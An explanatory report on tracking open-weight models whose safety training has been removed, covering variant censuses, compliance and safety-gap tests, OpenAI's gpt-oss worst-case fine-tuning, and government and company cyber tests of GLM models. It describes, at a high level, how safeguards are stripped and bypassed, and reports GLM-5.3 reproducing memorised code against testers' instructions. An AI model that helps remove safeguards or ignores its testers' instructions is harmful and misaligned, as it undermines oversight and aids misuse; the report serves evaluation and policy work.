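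The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the production of variants jumped. 10a Labs credits Ollama, which lets a developer install a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. One family of variants, available on Ollama by default, powers 30% of the applications.

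The explanation is reasonable, but most of the evidence for it is timing. 10a Labs does not compare these applications with ones built on ordinary models, which may have multiplied just as quickly. For someone monitoring a particular model, the useful hint is that a variant may reach many more developers once somebody packages it for easy installation.

Another 110 of the applications refer to Telegram, a messaging service where people can use a variant through a bot without installing anything.

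### Why other counts give other totals

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already reported 11,598, using a different method. Journalists have quoted Hugging Face's own listings, as in Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

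| Source | Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | To March 2025 | Variants that machine learning identified among more than 700,000 language models |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | To 9 September 2025 | Repositories that matched 18 search terms |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and data sets |
| NPR | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models listed under one type of safety removal |
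| Stokel-Walker | More than 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags |

The totals in this table are comparable only after several adjustments. Without them, the number of variants would appear to fall by 3,000 over a six-month period in which every study found growth.

Sokhansanj's search terms include "roleplay", which brings in models made for interactive fiction, some of which may refuse harmful requests as firmly as the models they were built from. Sokhansanj then used a set of rules to remove image generators and other models that don't write text, but kept ambiguous cases. 10a Labs had GPT-5 judge each candidate, and it rejected 30%.

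Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 includes both originals and compressed copies, so the closest match in the 10a Labs census is the 12,182 repositories left after excluding data sets, not the 3,471 originals.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the dates. At 89 originals a month, with 2.4 copies each, the 10a Labs census implies roughly 6,000 repositories between January 2024 and early September 2025. Sokhansanj's total is higher, but it also covers models from 2023 and the role-play models. That study predates the surge after November 2025.

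The same account ranks first in both studies. In Sokhansanj's data, it hosts 18.5% of the repositories and has 21.5% of the downloads, and the top five accounts together have 60.6% of the downloads. The article's abstract mistakenly says "top 5%" instead of "top five". 10a Labs repeats that error when citing the figure and also changes downloads to models, saying that the top 5% of producers made 60% of the models.

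Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Sokhansanj attributed only 10.1% of the tracked downloads to compressed copies, which would make these copies less important than 10a Labs suggests. But 21.5% of the downloads came from the account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest maker of compressed copies. These percentages are hard to reconcile unless people mostly downloaded uncompressed models from that account. The 10.1% is probably too low, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from metadata that was often incomplete.

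### Testing whether the variants comply

A tag shows what the uploader meant to do. To test whether the alterations had worked, Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the altered models, which comes from the preprint published a month before the article. The journal added a two-page annotation to the article in January 2026, which is worth checking before reusing these numbers.

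GPT-5 judged whether each reply complied, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj's reading 99.7% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the five judges Sokhansanj tried, agreed only 68.3% of the time, so the choice of judge could change a compliance rate by many percentage points. GPT-5's result here doesn't validate its work for 10a Labs, because sorting repositories based on their descriptions is a different task.

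The five unaltered models are not the parents of all 20 variants, so the gap between 80.0% and 19.2% is not a before-and-after measurement. One of the five, a DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model, complied with 39% of the prompts, more than twice the rate of any other unaltered model. Sokhansanj's selection also favoured the largest recent variant in each family, although the most common size in the collection is about 8 billion parameters.

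Many of the prompts asked for discriminatory text, propaganda or content restricted by EU or Chinese law, which almost any fluent model can write. For harmful instructions, a category that includes phishing scripts, compliance rose from about zero to more than 75%. These are averages over a small sample, but the difference is far too large to be explained by Sokhansanj's choice of models.

### What the counts leave out

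10a Labs acknowledges that it measured neither precision (how much of what it found was real) nor recall (how much of the real total it found). The true number depends on both:

*true number ≈ number found × precision / recall*

To illustrate with invented figures, if precision were 90% and recall 60%, the 3,471 originals would correspond to a true total of about 5,200. With 80% precision and 95% recall, the true total would be about 2,900.

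Checking precision would take little work. If someone read 300 of the classified repositories at random and found 270 correct, the estimated precision would be 90%, give or take about 3.4 points. Recall is harder to check because it depends on the repositories the search missed. Capture–recapture, a method from ecology, estimates the total by comparing two independent searches. If one finds n₁ variants, the other finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimate is n₁ × n₂ / m. Searches that found 6,000 and 5,000 variants, with 4,000 in common, would give an estimate of 7,500.

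Sokhansanj has published the underlying data, so researchers could try this with the 10a Labs list after matching the dates and units. The estimate would still be too low, because both searches depend heavily on labels and would miss many of the same unlabelled models. An uploader who wanted to avoid attention could give a variant a neutral name. If a hub began deleting models with obvious tags, its count would fall even if every uploader renamed their models and uploaded them again.

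The 10a Labs census also leaves out ModelScope, the Chinese code site Gitee, private repositories, self-hosted copies and direct downloads. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, and searches for common Chinese and Japanese terms hit that limit, so there are probably more applications in those languages than 10a Labs reports.

The counts also leave out access through hosted services. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one safety-removed model among the 529 on OpenRouter and treated hosting as a minor gap. That assumption is less safe now, because SC Media has since reported on a service that offers altered versions of open models, including GLM-5.3, through a browser or an API.

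### A model that complies may still be unable

The argument that a model is safe to release because it refuses harmful requests fails once a single working variant without those refusals exists. The 10a Labs census includes variants of models from Meta, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so any developer of a popular model should expect variants of its own.

A claim that a model is unable to do something is harder to refute. A variant may give a long answer to a question about growing a pathogen but get the method wrong, because the knowledge was never in the weights. Developers who filter their training data aim for this result. A census would count a compliant variant of a filtered model like any other, even if the claim of inability were true.

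The alteration may also have damaged the model. In Sokhansanj's tests, 2.6% of the altered models' replies were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, while the unaltered models produced neither. These low rates don't establish Sokhansanj's conclusion that safeguards can be removed without losing capability, because a model could become much worse at debugging a long program and still write fluent replies to 50 short prompts. Earlier studies cited in the article are better evidence. They found little loss on general benchmarks, though such benchmarks may not test the skills that an inability claim is about.

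If a variant fails a dangerous task, the original model may lack the skill, or the alteration may have impaired it. A verified success by a variant refutes the claim that the original lacks the skill, unless the variant is a merged model that may have got the skill from the other model used in the merge.

### Figures worth tracking for a single model

The total number of models on a hub with their safety training removed mostly reflects the hub's growth and the popularity of automated tools. Three figures about a single model's variants would be more useful for monitoring a claim that the model is unable to do something.

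The time to first variant is the number of days between the release of the weights and the first public variant that passes a compliance test. It is easy to calculate from publication dates on the hub, though neither 10a Labs nor Sokhansanj reports it. It is an upper limit on the time taken to remove the safety training, since somebody may have done so privately earlier. For ordinary small models it is probably close to useless by now, because NPR reports that automated removal can take as little as a few minutes, and developers should plan as if the figure were zero. It would be informative for a model whose developer claims its safeguards are tamper-resistant. If no working variant appeared for six months despite many attempts, that would be evidence for the claim.

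The number of copies indicates how likely a variant is to remain available, and it should count separate accounts and hubs instead of repositories. Suppose k accounts hold a variant and each disappears within a year with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − qᵏ. If q is 50%, a variant held by three accounts has an 87.5% chance of remaining available after a year, and one held by ten has a 99.9% chance. Accounts on the same hub are not independent, because the hub could change its rules and remove them all in a day. A variant on three hubs may therefore last longer than one held by ten accounts on a single hub.

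Measured capability retained is the most useful of these figures for an inability claim, and also the most expensive to obtain. Testers can calculate it on harmless tasks that draw on the relevant skill, such as ordinary debugging or textbook biology, which the original model will attempt without refusing:

*capability retained = (variant's score − guessing score) / (original's score − guessing score)*

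On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. If the original scores 75% and the variant 70%, the variant has retained 45 of the original's 50 points above guessing, or 90% of the measurable ability. If such a variant fails the dangerous tasks, that is fairly good evidence that the original can't do them either, at that level of effort. If the variant had retained only 40%, its failure would be almost no evidence about the original, and testers would need a less damaged variant.

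Nobody can test thousands of variants, but testing the two or three most widely copied versions of each important model is realistic. The most copied version is not always the most capable, so testers should add any variant that users describe as unusually strong. Measuring how much capability a variant retains also helps in interpreting a model's safety gap, because a variant that has lost capability makes the gap look smaller than it is.

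## Repeated capability tests of released weights

A capability test measures whether the underlying model can do a dangerous task, while a compliance test measures whether a variant will attempt it. Any laboratory with the hardware can run a capability test on the weights at any time after release. Of the indicators still available after an open release, capability tests provide the most direct evidence about a claim that a model cannot do such a task.

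Testers learn most from a re-test if they first repeat the developer's test with the developer's method, on a weights file whose hash matches the published hash, and then run it with the new method. In an invented example, a developer reports a score of 12%, the repeat gives 13%, and a newer scaffold gives 31%, so the scaffold added about 18 points. Testers who skip the repeat and report only the 31% can't rule out that a longer time limit caused most of the increase.

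### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most thorough public test of what a determined user could make an open-weight model do, and ran it before releasing the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The results contributed to the company's decision to publish the model.

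The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers. They first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe prompts, which did not lower its scores on a general science test.

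For biology, Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and in-house data sets. The released model scores zero on a set of long-form questions about making biological threats because it refuses every time. The fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%, so treating that zero as inability would have been a serious mistake. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that weakness.

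By contrast, when Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, its improvement on professional-level challenges it had not seen was small enough to be noise. In five simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps into a complete attack, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The researchers attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon.

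Other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points. Retrying raises the success rate slowly, and by extrapolation the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching source code offline could make that many attempts, but on a live system, hundreds of failures might well expose the attacker.

OpenAI based its argument for release on a comparison with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below "High", the level at which a model would, for example, give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored no better than o3, except on one biology test where it was a point ahead, so it should be below High too. External tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found the two models about equal. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*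 (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach High in either field. The inference is reasonable, but there was little room for error in biology, where OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High.

Wallace and colleagues set out to find the "ceiling" for misuse, but they measured a high lower bound. They acknowledge that they may have underestimated the ceiling, since their training sets were small, their scaffolds were basic, and they did not put back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. The result is still far more informative than a refusal rate, because they state the budget they used, which most attackers don't have. Methods have improved since the result came out in August 2025, and the only way to find out how much the improvements add for gpt-oss is to repeat the fine-tuning. Another team could do that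 on the public weights but couldn't copy the procedure exactly, because OpenAI withheld the fine-tuned model and published only an outline of the training.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these already matched or came close to the released gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally scored highest, but the researchers had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

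OpenAI had cut several biology data sets in gpt-oss's training material by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. After the same anti-refusal training, the two did about equally well on biology. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage from filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The most likely explanation is that gpt-oss's training material still contained a lot of biology text after the cut. Another difference is that Wallace and colleagues measured how much the model knew after light filtering, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how hard it was to teach the missing material back.

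### Measuring the safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, 2025) presents software that automatically removes a model's safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by editing the weights without any training. The user then compares the model before and after the removal.

An ideal comparison would use realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark and point out that publishing one could be a security risk in itself. They multiply two proxies instead:

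*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate*

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are mostly harmless, and the software reads the probability the model gives each option, so the test can measure the model's knowledge even if it would refuse to answer. The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. There are 283 requests on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks, and a language model judges the responses.

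Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models got larger. The formula makes it easy to see why, as in this invented example:

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, safeguards intact | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Small, safeguards removed | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Large, safeguards intact | 75% | 10% | 7.5% |
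| Large, safeguards removed | 75% | 95% | 71% |

The gap is 34 points for the small model and about 64 for the large one, although their safeguards were equally good and failed to the same extent. Removing the safeguards exposed more in the large model because it contained more knowledge.

Multiplying accuracy by compliance rate overstates the capability of very weak models. A model that knows nothing gets about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing, so if it complies with 95% of requests it scores 24%. For very small models, a good part of the measured gap may come from guessing. Subtracting the guessing score from accuracy before multiplying would fix this.

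A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on its score after its safeguards are removed, not on how much the score changes. A model with no working safeguards would show no change, however dangerous it is. The score after removal is a lower bound on the model's potential capability, because the toolkit removes refusals without teaching the model anything about weapons or hacking. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals and also trained the model in those areas. The toolkit results, their work, the tampering experiments by Che and colleagues, and the filtering study provide four kinds of evidence about what a determined user could reach.

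| Study | Models | What the testers did | Result | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its hazardous biology suppressed | Altered weights and internal activity | 66% accuracy, against 28% by prompting (one unlearning method) | Capability from below, far more tightly than prompting |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Removed refusals, trained skills, added browsing | Mostly at or below o3 | Capability from below, for a well-funded attacker with 2025 methods |
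| Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 405 billion parameters | Removed refusals only | Gap grows with size | Capability from below, with no new skills |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Models trained on filtered data | Hostile fine-tuning; answers supplied in the prompt | Knowledge hard to restore, easy to supply | Closest to a bound from above, but only on knowledge stored in the weights |

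Only the last row has much to say about a limit from above, and only up to the amount of fine-tuning that somebody tried.

### How rarely developers run these tests

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) checked how common such work is for the RAND publication *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They start from the premise that developers designed most current evaluations for hosted models, and that these miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

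Casper and colleagues found much the same in their smaller sample, where only one developer in ten reported hostile fine-tuning. The two counts overlap because Casper also co-wrote the RAND review. Dombrowski and colleagues separately found in 2025 that Meta had published no quantitative results for dangerous capabilities in its Llama models, that the brief safety section in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 report showed no sign of any attempt to break the safeguards, and that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations.

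For most open-weight models, outside testers have no serious baseline test to repeat. The first team to test a model with its safeguards off may do so months after release, when it is too late to respond to the results by withholding the weights.

### Government tests in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was its first public comparison of open and closed models. It covers Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which were both candidates for the leading open-weight model when they were released.

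AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could manage to ones that need ten years of experience. It also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The range AISI describes in detail has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

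On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not at the frontier seven months earlier. AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

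AISI calls the range results weaker evidence. It had few ranges, and when a model stalls, it is unclear whether the model lacks a hacking skill or loses track of a long task. The ranges also have no active defenders. But AISI did no special elicitation for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle. V4-Pro sometimes refused, mainly on reverse engineering, but complied after a few repeat attempts.

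Repeating the tests would be cheap. AISI estimates that a full run on a range, at 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Ten runs with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost about $460. The 70 short tasks, at five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, would use at most 875 million tokens, or roughly $400 at the same rate. Building good tasks is more expensive, but AISI has already done that. These estimates are for the model as published, and fine-tuning it first would cost far more.

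The American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of the weights instead of calling the developers' services. Anyone who doubts the DeepSeek results can therefore run the same files. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%.

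Government testers also have interests, which is a reason to be careful with the framing of their evaluations. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI did the evaluation in response to a presidential plan that directed it to assess Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the evaluation with the remark that "American AI dominates".

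CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its short tasks. The two institutes used different test sets, so their agreement is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of tests. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026) adds that this finding covers only attacks by prompt.

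The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking tasks, and that its safeguards did not hinder exploit development or attacks. By the end of August, there was an even stronger open-weight model.

### GLM-5.3, from announcement to outside tests

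On Friday 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and first gave access to selected security partners, in controlled environments. The case shows how quickly outsiders can test an important release and how far their results agree.

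Z.AI published its own scores for GLM-5.3 with the announcement, and Baptista and Chen reported them for Reuters that day. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm security flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified the figures at that point.

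According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training are included in the downloaded weights. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying a release of weights on safety grounds. Concordia co-wrote Z.ai's risk framework, so it is not neutral, but the researcher may well be right. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter item, describes the two-week delay as a temporary guardrail, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use their most capable hacking models.

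The outside findings came out over the following two months. The dates count from 28 August, two weeks after the announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3; security partners get access | 14 before |
| About 28 August | Z.AI publishes the weights | 0 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment | About 20 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its tests | About 32 |
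| By 30 October | The security company Irregular publishes its tests | About 63 |

The delay was similar for GLM-5.2. Z.AI published the weights on 16 June, CAISI dated its report 8 July, and NIST put its summary online on 17 July, a month after the release. Three to four weeks is quick for careful testing, but the first published assessment of GLM-5.3 came 34 days after the announcement. A two-week hold was therefore too short for those findings to influence the decision to publish the weights.

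CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it lagged the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That is at the short end of the range AISI gave in July for the previous generation.

In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking capability available to malicious actors, and acknowledged that defenders can use it too.

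The main comparison used ExploitBench, which The Decoder describes as 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%). If the two models were equally good and the attempts independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time, so the models are indistinguishable on this test.

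The 12% and Z.AI's own 54.4% measure different things. Z.AI averaged how far the model got through the stages of an exploit, while Anthropic counted only finished exploits. Z.AI also compared its model with Mythos 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview. Depending on which pair of figures they quoted, someone could argue that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's models or that it was well behind them.

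Anthropic's second benchmark, an internal one, gives weaker evidence. On 100 randomly selected tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program 4% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 6% for Mythos and 0% for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were equally able, all four successes would still fall to GLM-5.3 one time in 16. By the rule of three, a model with no successes in 100 tries could have a true success rate of up to 3%. Kimi K3's zero is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

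The tests on real software gave more convincing evidence. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3, working with human researchers, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone visiting a malicious web page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public, which took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time and cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. Many inability claims assume that an attacker needs money or skill. This exploit required little money or human time, though the people involved were professionals.

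Anthropic also altered the weights to remove refusals. According to Tom's Hardware, the altered GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and the altered Flash version refused 14%. Kumari writes that the model still performed most of its normal tasks. SC Media described a hosted altered version, so outsiders don't need to alter the weights themselves.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, competes with Z.AI and, according to Tom's Hardware, is preparing to list its shares. It gains if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous. This conflict of interest matters less for the capability results, because Z.AI was the first to announce that its model was exceptionally good at hacking, and CAISI agreed. It matters more for the conclusion about added risk, which depends on what attackers could already get elsewhere, and so depends heavily on the comparison Anthropic chose.

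### A re-test can also overstate

Irregular tested GLM-5.3's officially released weights on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model never refused and completed three scenarios at least once each, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's hosted flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had completed nine of ten, although the Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

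Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on open-source programs with deliberately inserted vulnerabilities. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original program can easily find the inserted flaw by comparing the two versions. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Cutting off internet access, the usual precaution, does not prevent this.

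The 80% of successes that involved remembered code still have some value as evidence. In some runs the remembered code gave an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding that the model had already made. The score is still a lower bound on success at that particular test, but it may overstate what the model can do to a company's private software, which was never in the training data and is the concern of many risk models. Testers can deal with part of the problem by writing new target programs for each round. Anthropic's session on previously unknown flaws avoids most of it, since the model could not have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

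### What re-tests miss

The GLM models also show how much a re-test can miss. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same design as GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, but went through more extensive post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's skills and behaviour. GLM-5.2 had failed every task when Anthropic tried it on an internal benchmark. A monitor would have taken this as evidence that GLM-5.2 cannot do this kind of work, but if Z.AI built GLM-5.3 from the same underlying weights, as the identical design suggests, further training was enough to bring out the ability.

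This is hard to reconcile with the gpt-oss experiment, in which OpenAI trained a model on hacking and saw almost no improvement. The reason could be that OpenAI had 264 training challenges and an already heavily trained model, while Z.AI was spending on a flagship release. Whatever the reason, a failed attempt at fine-tuning shows only that one training recipe didn't work.

Public re-tests cover only the published weights and whatever modifications the testers thought of. They would have missed an effective modification of GLM-5.2 that a criminal group or an intelligence service had found privately.

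Cost limits the deeper tests. Rerunning AISI's benchmarks on a published model costs hundreds of dollars, but Wallace and colleagues had in mind a budget in the millions. The Safety Gap Toolkit, a public tool that makes this kind of test easier, can modify models up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight high-end graphics processors. GLM-5.2 is more than twice that size, so the toolkit doesn't work on the models that most need testing. A few well-funded institutes and rival developers can run these tests, and each chooses which models to test.

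These tests cover few models and few capabilities. AISI selects models that might lead the open-weight field, and its July comparison covered two, while RAND's review had found 37 model families in 16 months. Nearly all the 2026 tests of GLM and Kimi models described here concern hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. Browser exploit results, for example, are not evidence that GLM-5.3 can't help someone make a pathogen. Hacking is convenient to test because a break-in either succeeds or fails, and attacking a test network harms nobody. Testing biology requires experts to write and grade questions that testers can't safely publish. The fullest public example of biology testing is still OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which the company did to decide whether to release its own model.

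Testers pay the least attention to old models. Z.AI released GLM-5.2's successor about six weeks after CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. Once a successor is out, testers mostly run the older model as a comparison, with standard settings and no special effort at elicitation. Anthropic's score of zero for GLM-5.2 came from this kind of test. A laboratory that spent a month on last year's model would have little to announce unless it succeeded.

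## Capability reports from users and public leaderboards

Government institutes test a few leading models, while users try almost everything else, including small models and obscure fine-tunes. Users post what they find on model pages, in forums and on leaderboards. Their reports are free for the developer and can appear within days of a release, but the quality varies widely.

### Who reports, and where

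Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes a model card as an account of the model "from the author's perspective", so any scores in it are the uploader's own claims. Since February 2026, any user has also been able to submit a result for any model through a pull request, a proposed change to the files in a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026). The result appears with a "community" label even if the model's author never approves it. Submitters can link to a paper, a testing platform or the logs of the run. Each benchmark has a published specification so that others can repeat the test.

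Model authors can close these pull requests or hide results, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), so a developer could hide a score that contradicts its claim that a model lacks a capability. But the site records who changed each evaluation file and when, so anyone monitoring a model should check that history and the closed requests as well as the leaderboard. The first benchmarks in the system were MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE, which test academic knowledge and reasoning rather than hacking or weapons work.

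According to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations*, the company's staff used to evaluate and rank open models themselves on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Other groups run leaderboards for particular uses, and results for the same model often differ between sources. The EvalEval Coalition, a cross-institutional project, launched a shared reporting scheme called Every Eval Ever in February 2026 because results were scattered across papers, leaderboards, blog posts and logs.

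Arena, a site formerly run by the research group LMSYS, collects preferences instead of test scores. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes to ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))*

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. If model A leads by 100 points, voters prefer its answer about 64% of the time. They may prefer it for its style, and they can judge correctness only on subjects they know, so a wrong but confident answer about growing a virus could easily win.

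| Channel | Who contributes | What it mostly reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The uploader | Favourable benchmark scores |
| Community scores on Hugging Face | Any user | Scores on the registered benchmarks |
| Independent testing companies, such as Artificial Analysis | Paid staff | General ability, often as a single index |
| Arena | Visitors who vote | Which answers people prefer |
| Forums and repository discussions | Hobbyists, developers, hosting companies | Faults, surprises, failed attempts to match a claimed score |

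### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, users and independent testers exposed a false capability claim about an open-weight model within days. On 5 September Matt Shumer, head of the AI writing company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, which he said was a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it the world's top open-source model. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* quotes his claim that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested". Shumer credited reflection tuning, which trains a model to check and correct a draft answer before replying, and synthetic training data from the startup Glaive AI.

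Journalists initially repeated the scores reported for Reflection 70B. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024) explains that the outlet attributed them to Shumer because it lacked the time and resources to run its own tests. Some researchers doubted the scores immediately, according to Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection*. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis reported that Reflection 70B did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposedly fine-tuned from, and only matched the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU.

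The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that Shumer blamed the upload, saying that the files on Hugging Face were a mix of several models and that his internal version did better. He then gave Artificial Analysis access to a private API. The API's model performed impressively, though still below the original claims, and Artificial Analysis could not tell which model it was testing. Newly uploaded weights did significantly worse than the private API. Users also found signs that the API sometimes passed requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

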